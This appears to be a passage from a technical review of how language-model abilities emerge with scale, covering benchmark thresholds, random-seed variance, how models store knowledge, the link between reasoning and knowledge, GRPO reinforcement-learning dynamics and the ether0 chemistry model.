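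Du and colleagues found that performance on eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold remained when they re-scored the two exams with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

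Du and colleagues also argued that a smooth score can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose each letter is correct equally often on a four-option exam. A model that always answers A with complete confidence has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. One that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is much better, though neither model does better than chance on the questions. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as ability, and their models reached that level only at the tipping point. They suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results of Schaeffer and colleagues, where they calculate that only the largest model beat guessing. That calculation relies on a guess about how Schaeffer's team scaled its scores.

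The tipping point is stronger evidence of a slope change than of a level shift, because performance was flat and then climbed gradually as loss fell further. The re-scoring covered the two exams but not the mathematics problems, where a chain of steps could have produced the flat stretch. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to that team's text and way of splitting it into tokens, so it is not a general threshold.

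Average scores can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions changes in opposite directions. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) examined 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. As training computation grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled, and the average hardly moved. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

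One of the hardest questions is to complete the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this option an average probability of 18%, less than any other, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy". They had apparently learned which way heat flows but failed to account for the word "doesn't". Random guessing would do better, so a model's score can fall when it has learned only part of what a question requires, then rise once it learns the rest.

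When Wu and Lo used smoother scoring, the sharp rise disappeared on a set of questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and arithmetic. A weakness in their account of the flat stretch is that they defined difficulty by the results of the same smaller models that form the early part of each curve. Questions that those models did badly on by chance would be placed in the hardest group, so some of the later improvement could be regression to the mean.

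### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Charts that plot test scores against model size usually show one training run per size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In work published in 2025 and 2026, researchers examine the effect of changing only the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, and a developer who trains one model per size will probably see something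 close to the most common result.

Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size might see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the fourth size is needed for the skill. Another developer, using the same method and data, might see the first success at the second size. Both jumps are real, in the sense that each model either has the skill or lacks it, but neither marks a fixed size at which the skill becomes possible.

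The split also appeared on MMLU. Retraining large models many times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised part of its upper layers and retrained it from 80 different starting points. When MMLU material made up 5% of the new training text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all scored at about chance or better. The split at 10% remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the accuracy threshold had not caused it.

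However, this result is weak evidence about scientific knowledge, because the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the answer format. Guessing on a four-option exam would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model failed to give a valid letter.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a string that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied by seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.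 At the two largest sizes, all ten runs succeeded.

The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Before the rise, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards they focused on the few tokens needed for the task. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns of 16 such parts into the model saved just before the rise, that model gained most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than a chart alone because it shows that a specific change in the network is enough to produce most of the improvement.

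The same experiments help explain how training loss can fall smoothly while individual skills arrive suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to predict 16 digits, each of which depended on three digits earlier in the sequence. The total loss fell in visible steps, one each time the network learned the rule for a digit. If predicting ordinary text requires many thousands of such rules, and a model learns them at different times, the steps would blur into a smooth curve. Sudden gains also occur during reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards rather than text prediction.

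By late 2026, the evidence fully supported neither original position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that the choice of score explains some reported cases of sudden improvement, but that researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks. According to the review, which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism is still an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, gives a useful standard for claims of emergence, which are stronger if they hold under a different score, question subset and prompt, and if there is evidence of a mechanism.

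The Pythia results come closest to meeting that standard, but they cover copying strings and similar simple tasks, in models far smaller than those that answer research questions. The evidence on exam questions comes from larger models but does not demonstrate the mechanism to a comparable degree. When scores rise sharply on a difficult science benchmark, harsh scoring and similar question difficulty are therefore the first explanations to check, though neither can be assumed.

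### When only a complete answer has value

A sudden rise in test scores can matter even when the scoring method explains all of it. A mathematician cannot use a proof with a false ninth step, and a chemist cannot use a synthesis that fails before the end, so exact scoring measures what they need. If accuracy per step rises from 60% to 80%, a model goes from almost never completing a ten-step task to completing it about once in nine attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds in about nine attempts out of ten. As in the AlphaFold example, usefulness can cross a threshold even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, conceding that the best way to score a task arguably depends on human preferences.

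How suddenly a model becomes useful depends on what the user can do with its failures. An expert may be able to repair a proof with one bad step, so for that person a score with partial credit is closer to the model's true value. Someone with an automatic proof checker can discard failures quickly. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 68% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which makes the model useful well before it is reliable. A chemist who must spend a week in the laboratory testing each proposed synthesis can't discard failures so quickly, and may get little from the model until most of its complete answers work.

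## What stored knowledge contributes

Each step of a scientific derivation can depend on a fact, such as a boiling point or the function of an enzyme. A model without tools must get these facts from the question or from its own parameters. The number of facts it stores grows with its size and training, but in a different pattern from its ability to complete a chain of steps.

### How facts get into the parameters

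Most layers of a language model combine attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that feed-forward networks work as a memory, mainly in the lower and middle layers. Some weights respond to a pattern in the text, such as "the melting point of gallium is". Others then raise the probability of whatever usually followed that pattern in training, here about 30 °C. Researchers have changed individual facts by editing weights in the middle layers, which supports this account.

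A model rarely learns a fact from a single mention in its training text. Each mention adjusts the model's weights a little, and unrelated text then changes many of the same weights. Despite this interference, the model retains a fact that comes up thousands of times, but it may lose one that comes up only a dozen times.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A bit settles one yes-or-no question, so a melting point given as a whole number from 0 to 511 °C takes 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the details as accurately as it did.

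Models of various sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. A rare fact therefore takes up twice as many parameters as a common one, unless it is repeated ten times as often.

The birth dates in the biographies cover 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so each one takes log₂(12 × 28 × 200), or 16.04 bits. One of 200 birth cities takes 7.64 bits, one of 300 universities 8.23, one of 100 fields of study 6.64 and one of 263 employers 8.04. A random pronoun adds 1 bit, and the city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. Leaving out names, the total is about 47.6 bits per person, which matches the figure in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). A model with a billion parameters could store 42 million such people at 2 bits per parameter, or 21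 million if each person appeared only 100 times.

By the same rule, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But most training text contains little worth storing, and it competes for the same parameters. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if those facts were presented 100 times, but by only a factor of 3 if they were presented 300 times. Putting a special token in front of each useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss at 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

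Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured it on random data, which a model can only memorise, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can also retrieve to answer a question. On either estimate, storage grows in proportion to model size, without a sudden jump. Morris and colleagues did find a transition as they enlarged the training set, with models memorising until their capacity was full and only then beginning to generalise.

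### Why many facts average into a smooth curve

The researchers who built BIG-Bench reported in 2022 that the tasks on which models improved gradually and predictably usually relied heavily on knowledge or memorisation. Tasks on which performance jumped at some model size often involved several steps or a brittle scoring rule. These two explanations are hard to separate because tests of multi-step problems often give credit only for a complete answer. On some tasks that needed little knowledge, models showed no sudden improvement at all. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) describes a BIG-Bench task based on a board game that imitates scientific investigation, in which the solver has to interpret explanations written in symbols. People solved it fully, while language models did no better than chance.

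Knowledge of a single fact can still appear abruptly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking each new model about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest run by a Chinese university's Linux group. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from the 2023 contest.

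Even if a model learns each fact abruptly, its score on a test of many unrelated facts rises gradually. If a test covers 1,000 such facts and the next model has a 10% chance of learning each one, the expected gain is 100 questions, and chance would typically move it by only about 10 in either direction. A much larger gain would require a cause that affected many facts at once.

To measure the overall pattern, Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. The table shows how many percentage points each tenfold increase in parameters added.

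| Tier | 1 (best known) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (most obscure) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold increase | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Scores within a tier can rise steeply as models get larger. On tier 3, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest reached 97%. But the rise happens at a different model size in each tier, so the overall score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. A benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty produces the same effect.

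Li built some of this regularity into the test. Li assigned each question to a tier based on the weakest of six reference models that answered it correctly, discarded questions that a weaker model answered correctly but a stronger one missed, and put equal numbers of questions in each tier. A less balanced set of questions would produce a bumpier curve.

The statistics of language give an independent reason to expect gradual gains. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words and names occur, the item ranked r appears about 1/r as often as the most common one. If the most common fact appears a billion times in the training text, a million facts appear at least 1,000 times and ten million at least 100 times. Larger models learn rarer facts, and there is no gap in the frequencies that would make progress stall and then jump. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*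 (2026) finds that limited capacity is enough to produce a scaling law in a much simpler setting, where a model predicts each token only from the one before it.

Scores on knowledge questions can still rise sharply if each question requires several facts, for the same reason that scores on ten-step derivations do.

### Having a fact and using it

A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it when a problem requires it. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish missing knowledge from poor use of it. They first combined ten existing benchmarks, including GPQA, into a suite called SciReas, whose 15,567 questions cover subjects including physics, biology, medicine and engineering. The team sampled 20 questions from each candidate subtask and kept the subtask only if all 20 required both outside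 knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

SciReas-Pro is a harder subset of 1,260 questions, each of which OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly at low reasoning effort and correctly at high effort. The same stored facts were available both times. The researchers examined 80 of the failures by hand and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning. GPT-5's scores at low and high effort differed by 3.0 points on the full suite and 12.2 points on the subset. But 1,172 of the subset's questions contain numerical quantities, so it mostly tests reasoning that involves calculation.

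To study knowledge, the team developed a probe called KRUX, which works in three steps:

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the general facts from this reasoning as standalone sentences, without details specific to the question.
3. The model being tested receives these sentences along with the question.

The team tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also fine-tuned each of them on R1's reasoning about mathematics, about science and engineering (STEM), or about both. The next table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with facts from its own reasoning and with facts from R1's. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and LAB-Bench tests practical biology, such as laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. The team used only parts of these two benchmarks.

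| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts | LAB-Bench, own facts | LAB-Bench, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, STEM | 41.6 | 52.5 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen, maths | 39.5 | 53.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen, both | 40.8 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama | 29.1 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 60.5 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
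| Llama, STEM | 39.0 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama, maths | 36.2 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 69.0 | 34.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama, both | 39.4 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

When given facts from R1, the original instruction-tuned models beat their reasoning-trained versions by at least 10% in relative terms on GPQA and LAB-Bench. On GPQA, Qwen led its best fine-tuned version by 5.6 points and Llama led its own by 4.1. The pattern did not fully hold on MMLU-Pro, where Llama scored 60.5 with R1's facts, while the version trained on both subjects scored 63.8 without them.

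The reasoning-trained models also gained from R1's facts. For Qwen on GPQA, the facts alone added 13.0 points, reasoning training on both subjects added 6.6, and the two together added 20.2, slightly more than the sum. Llama showed the same pattern, with gains of 14.5, 10.4 and 25.7 points. If most questions required improvements in both knowledge and reasoning, the combination would add much more than the sum of the separate gains. On this evidence, knowledge and reasoning do not combine to produce a sudden rise in GPQA scores, at least in small models.

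The team then examined whether reasoning training helps a model recall facts it already holds. They made a quiz from the facts that the maths-trained models had used on science questions. The original models did about as well on it as the maths-trained ones, so the training had added little scientific knowledge. On the GPQA facts, for example, Qwen scored 72.3% and its maths-trained version 73.0%. Yet giving these facts to the original Qwen raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.0 to 63.7. The original model could recall most of them when asked directly, but had not done so on its own while solving the problem.

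R1's sentences may help by showing which facts are relevant, as well as by supplying knowledge. The published example is a question about which of four structures is not involved in a therapy that makes cells skip part of a gene. According to one extracted sentence, R-loops play no direct part in the relevant process, and according to another, the polyA tail is unrelated to it. Both structures are answer options, so the sentences reduce four choices to two. The researchers found no leaked answers in 300 cases they checked. The gains also persisted when they mixed in facts from five other questions on the same subject, but extra facts only dilute a hint and do not remove it.

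The models are also small and learned to reason by imitating R1's written solutions, so the results may not carry over to the largest models or to models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Recall and reasoning across 24 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 16 open models on 24 benchmarks. They classed eight benchmarks as mainly recall and sixteen as mainly reasoning, while treating the two as ends of a continuum. They put GPQA Diamond in the reasoning group even though it requires a lot of expert knowledge. Within model families, knowledge scores rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores did. Instructing models to reason step by step improved the reasoning scores of 14 models but the knowledge scores of only 9, and the overall change in knowledge scores was not statistically significant.

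The test of obscure facts gave a similar result. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without extended reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, concentrated in the middle tiers and absent in the most obscure one. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a fact it holds weakly or work out which fact a complicated question requires, but it cannot recover an arbitrary fact that the model never learned in training.

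Wang and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models. On SciQ, a school-science benchmark, a simple classifier could often identify the correct option from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state before the model wrote anything. On a mathematics benchmark, the classifier did only slightly better than always choosing the most common answer. Another internal measure seemed to put all 24 benchmarks in order, but most of that order disappeared when every question ended with the same words.

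Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much a model can recall. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" on SciQ and the mathematics benchmark lowered accuracy by a median of 35 points. Adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option lowered it by only about 1 point. Many correct answers apparently depended on recognising the right option, though models may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above".

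### When looking up a fact is enough

If a model lacks only a fact, a search tool can substitute for extra parameters. This works best when the fact is written down somewhere and the question shows what to look for, as with the melting point of a named compound. Search should help most with rare facts. Earlier research that Li reviews found that models were unreliable on less popular facts and that retrieval succeeded when they could not recall the answer.

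KRUX gives a fairly generous estimate of how much lookup could help small models, because a much stronger model had already chosen the facts. Even then, none of the eight versions reached 55% on GPQA. Similarly, skilled outsiders with web access scored about half as high as experts on GPQA. They could look up any term, but they lacked the background to judge which principle applied.

A model must also recognise when it lacks information. According to research cited by Wang and colleagues, models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and sometimes fall back on memory even when given enough information. If a reaction fails because the solvent contains traces of water, a chemist can find the explanation in a handbook, but only after suspecting water. That suspicion comes from knowledge the chemist already has.

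Some laboratory skills are never written down, such as judging by eye when a suspension of crystals is ready to filter. A model cannot learn these skills from pre-training on text or find them with a search tool, so neither more parameters nor better search will supply them.

### Which jumps knowledge can cause

Stored knowledge is unlikely to cause a lasting change in the rate of capability gains unless models start to grow faster. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a given model size rose by only 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). By one estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of general capability has halved every three and a half months. If the number needed for a given level of factual knowledge had fallen as quickly, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

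A much larger model can still produce a jump when scores are plotted by date. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% on Li's test, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. On the trend for open models, the ten-point gain over GPT-5.4 corresponds to a model more than four times as large. This is a rough inference, because OpenAI does not publish model sizes and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. Refusals also distort the scores. Li attributes Claude Opus's drop from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 mainly to more frequent refusals.

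New training data could cause a jump without a larger model. A developer that obtained a large archive of laboratory records would add many related facts at once rather than independently. Better labelling of useful text could have a similar effect, since it raised capacity tenfold in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Li's flat trend suggests that no such change has had a large general effect so far. But the test consists mostly of questions about institutions, places and computer scientists, so it could easily miss a jump in chemistry.

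A model is most likely to cross a threshold on narrow questions, where it may need only one more fact, from a larger memory or a search. It can also improve suddenly by making better use of facts it already has. Llama-3.1-8B gained eight points on GPQA after training on mathematics alone, although its knowledge of the relevant science had barely changed.

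## What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly changes how often a model finds a correct solution, and teaches it few new facts. The model learns from its own attempts, so it has no success to build on when it never solves a problem. On a single kind of problem, the success rate can therefore stay near zero for hundreds of rounds of training and then climb to near 100%. This threshold crossing can happen without any change in the training method.

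### One training round on a chemistry problem

Suppose a model is asked to propose a molecule with the formula C₄H₈O that contains a ketone, a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen and attached to two other carbons. The answer is butanone, which the model can write as CCC(=O)C in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as text.

Many open reasoning models learn through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round on this problem has four steps:

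1. The model writes a group of answers, say 16, each with its own chain of reasoning. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if the formula and the ketone are both right, and 0 otherwise. Diethyl ether fails because it has too many hydrogen atoms. Butanal has the right atoms but no ketone, so it fails too.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group.
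4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

The comparison in the third step gives each answer an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, which means that rare successes count for more. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a correct answer that includes a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely.

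Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, write out the full quantity that the fourth step tries to increase. For each answer it is

(1/L) × Σ [min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD],

where the sum runs over the answer's L tokens and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing by changing a token's probability too much in one round. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

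### Why learning can stall and then take off

If all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
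|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a mixed group | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 97% | 100% | 56% | 15% |

The model learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98 in 100 groups are useless for training. Each success makes further successes a little more likely, so the model has more to learn from in later rounds.

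In a simple model, all the problems in a family have the same success rate p, and training changes only the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Without its clipping and penalty terms, the GRPO formula raises the log-odds after each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With groups of 16, a run that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90% spends about 86% of its rounds reaching 1%, another 10% going from 1% to 10%, and the remaining 4% going from 10% to 90%. A chart of the success rate would look flat for most of the run and then almost vertical.

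Uninformative groups are also a practical problem. Narayanan and colleagues report that such groups could make up as much as 90% of a training round. A common remedy is to discard them and draw new problems, which takes ten times as many attempts when 90% are discarded. The team instead kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed groups and drew part of each round from it. When they trained a model to predict reaction products, the share of useful groups began at 30%. With the store, it soon rose to 50–60% and later stayed above 40%, while without the store it fell to nearly 20%. Accuracy on new problems also rose faster with the store.

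Partial credit can also get stalled training moving again. For problems like the one about butanone, the team gave half a point to answers that had the right formula but missed the other requirement. Butanal would then earn 0.5, and the model could still learn from a group with no correct answers.

### Whether training creates ability or makes it reliable

A model that goes from solving a problem once in 50 attempts to solving it every time has crossed a threshold in reliability. Whether it has gained a new ability is a different matter, since it could already solve the problem occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they generate n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

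pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one attempt in 1,024 is correct, a random selection of 256 attempts has a 25% chance of containing it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with diagrams, where training had usually started from an instruction-tuned model.

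The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong results on AIME24 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

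An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 70% of a benchmark's problems and no chance on the rest. Training raises the chance to 60% on most of these solvable problems but reduces it to zero on the others, leaving 60% of the benchmark solvable. With one attempt, the base model scores 3.5% and the trained model 36%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 38 attempts and leads by 70% to 60% at 128.

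Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing on AIME24. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, they also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. They concluded that training with the methods of the time made the model produce existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones.

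A base model could also reach some of these answers by luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME24, excluding one ambiguous case, the base model produced at least one valid argument for five of the six problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is less likely because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

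Coverage fell only slightly in their most controlled experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
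| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 training steps, which reduced coverage by less than a percentage point. Longer training mainly improved the model on problems it had already seen. Three of the five other algorithms the team tried solved between 69.2% and 69.7% of the new problems when given 256 attempts, matching or slightly exceeding the base model. The evidence that training fails to extend coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that training necessarily reduces coverage.

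Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by another model, did extend coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every value of k they tested. Distillation shows the model solutions that it might never have produced by itself.

### Problems that the base model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on problems that a model was unlikely to have encountered before. The team adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes, and invented a programming language for writing solutions. In one family of problems, a program had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others. The team wrote 742 of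 these problems for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts.

GRPO was first run with a reward only for programs that passed every test case. As the stall calculation predicts, this produced no improvement. The reward was then changed to the share of test cases passed. It rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

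After a warm-up on the partial reward, the team switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose suddenly and ended close to 100%. The researchers call this grokking, meaning sudden success after a long period of apparently fruitless training.

The rarity of correct programs helps explain the length of the plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, that produces one correct program about every 13 steps. The team found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model from another developer and in a second family of Manufactoria problems.

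A sudden jump also appeared in a task closer to science, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside rotating or moving polygons. Each program had to give the ball's position at a stated time. On a mixture of six kinds of simulation, the success rate stayed near zero until about training step 200, then rose abruptly to around 70%.

The warm-up did not always help. On a harder Manufactoria family, the partial reward rose modestly and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on easier problems was also unreliable. The model mastered the colour-sequence family after practising on pattern-matching problems, but made little progress after practising on equally difficult problems that treated the colours as binary numbers. A plateau alone therefore does not show whether further training will lead to success.

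### What would reconcile the two results

When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions from the start, their model learned nothing, as Yue and colleagues would expect for a problem outside the base model's reach. The warm-up gave the model more information by awarding partial credit, so a program that passed six out of ten test cases earned more than one that passed five. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had learned only from whether their final answers were right or wrong.

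The problems also differed. Competition mathematics is common in training text, so a base model has probably seen most of the necessary techniques, and training can only make it use them more often. A model has far more to learn when the programming language is newly invented. Sun and colleagues also spent hundreds of training steps on one family of problems, whereas a mixed set gives the model few chances to practise any single hard problem. They argue that average scores on mixed sets hide what happens on problems a model cannot yet solve, and conclude that training can both sharpen old skills and teach new ones, depending on the set-up.

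Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. If a model fails in 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts at a problem would produce at least one success 86% of the time. Judged at k = 10,000, the base model could already solve the problems, even though the test at k = 128 found no successes. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k even random typing would succeed. A sensible limit on k is the number of attempts someone could realistically generate and check.

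Researchers could narrow the dispute further by sampling the base model 100,000 times on the Manufactoria problems to look for a single correct program, and by applying partial rewards to the competition problems that Yue's trained models never solved. These tests are still needed despite newer theory. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) explains the effect of additional training as selection among strategies, which is compatible with both results if the successful strategy can start out too rare for an ordinary test to detect.

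Reinforcement learning can push test scores past a threshold either by making an existing ability reliable or by finding a method that the base model practically never uses. If it only makes an existing ability reliable, repeated attempts by the base model show in advance which problems are within reach. This test misses some of the gains that come from new methods.

### ether0, a reasoning model for chemistry

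Narayanan and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, applied the method to chemistry. Their 24-billion-parameter model, ether0, starts from Mistral-Small, a general-purpose open model. They trained it on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. The table lists the largest tasks and the multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Problems | How the software checks an answer |
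|---|---|---|
| Change a molecule's solubility in water | 115,977 | A trained model predicts the solubility, and code checks the other requirements |
| Write the structure of a named compound | 74,994 | Comparison with the known structure |
| Complete a fragment of a molecule | 74,990 | Code checks that the result is a valid molecule |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula and chemical groups | 74,562 | Code checks both |
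| Identify a natural substance from its formula and origin | 74,164 | The answer must closely resemble the known structure |
| Find a one-step synthesis | 67,252 | A trained model predicts the product, and a catalogue shows whether the ingredients are on sale |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 61,205 | Comparison with the recorded product |
| Choose the molecule with a given property | about 16,000 | Answer key based on experiments |

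An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and in the required format. Training had four phases:

1. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Small on 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, in shortened form. They kept examples with wrong answers, because R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many tasks and the aim was only to teach a style of reasoning.
2. They used GRPO to train seven specialist models, each on one task or a group of related tasks.
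3. They collected 186,010 correct solutions from the specialists' training runs and fine-tuned a single model on them.
4. They trained this model on all the tasks together for 434 steps, which took four days on 384 GPUs (the specialised chips on which developers train models).

Accuracy on many tasks was very low after the first phase, and it rose substantially on all of them during specialist training. The third phase transferred most of these gains to the single model but lost some accuracy on tasks such as changing solubility. The final phase recovered the lost accuracy, and the finished model matched or beat the specialists.

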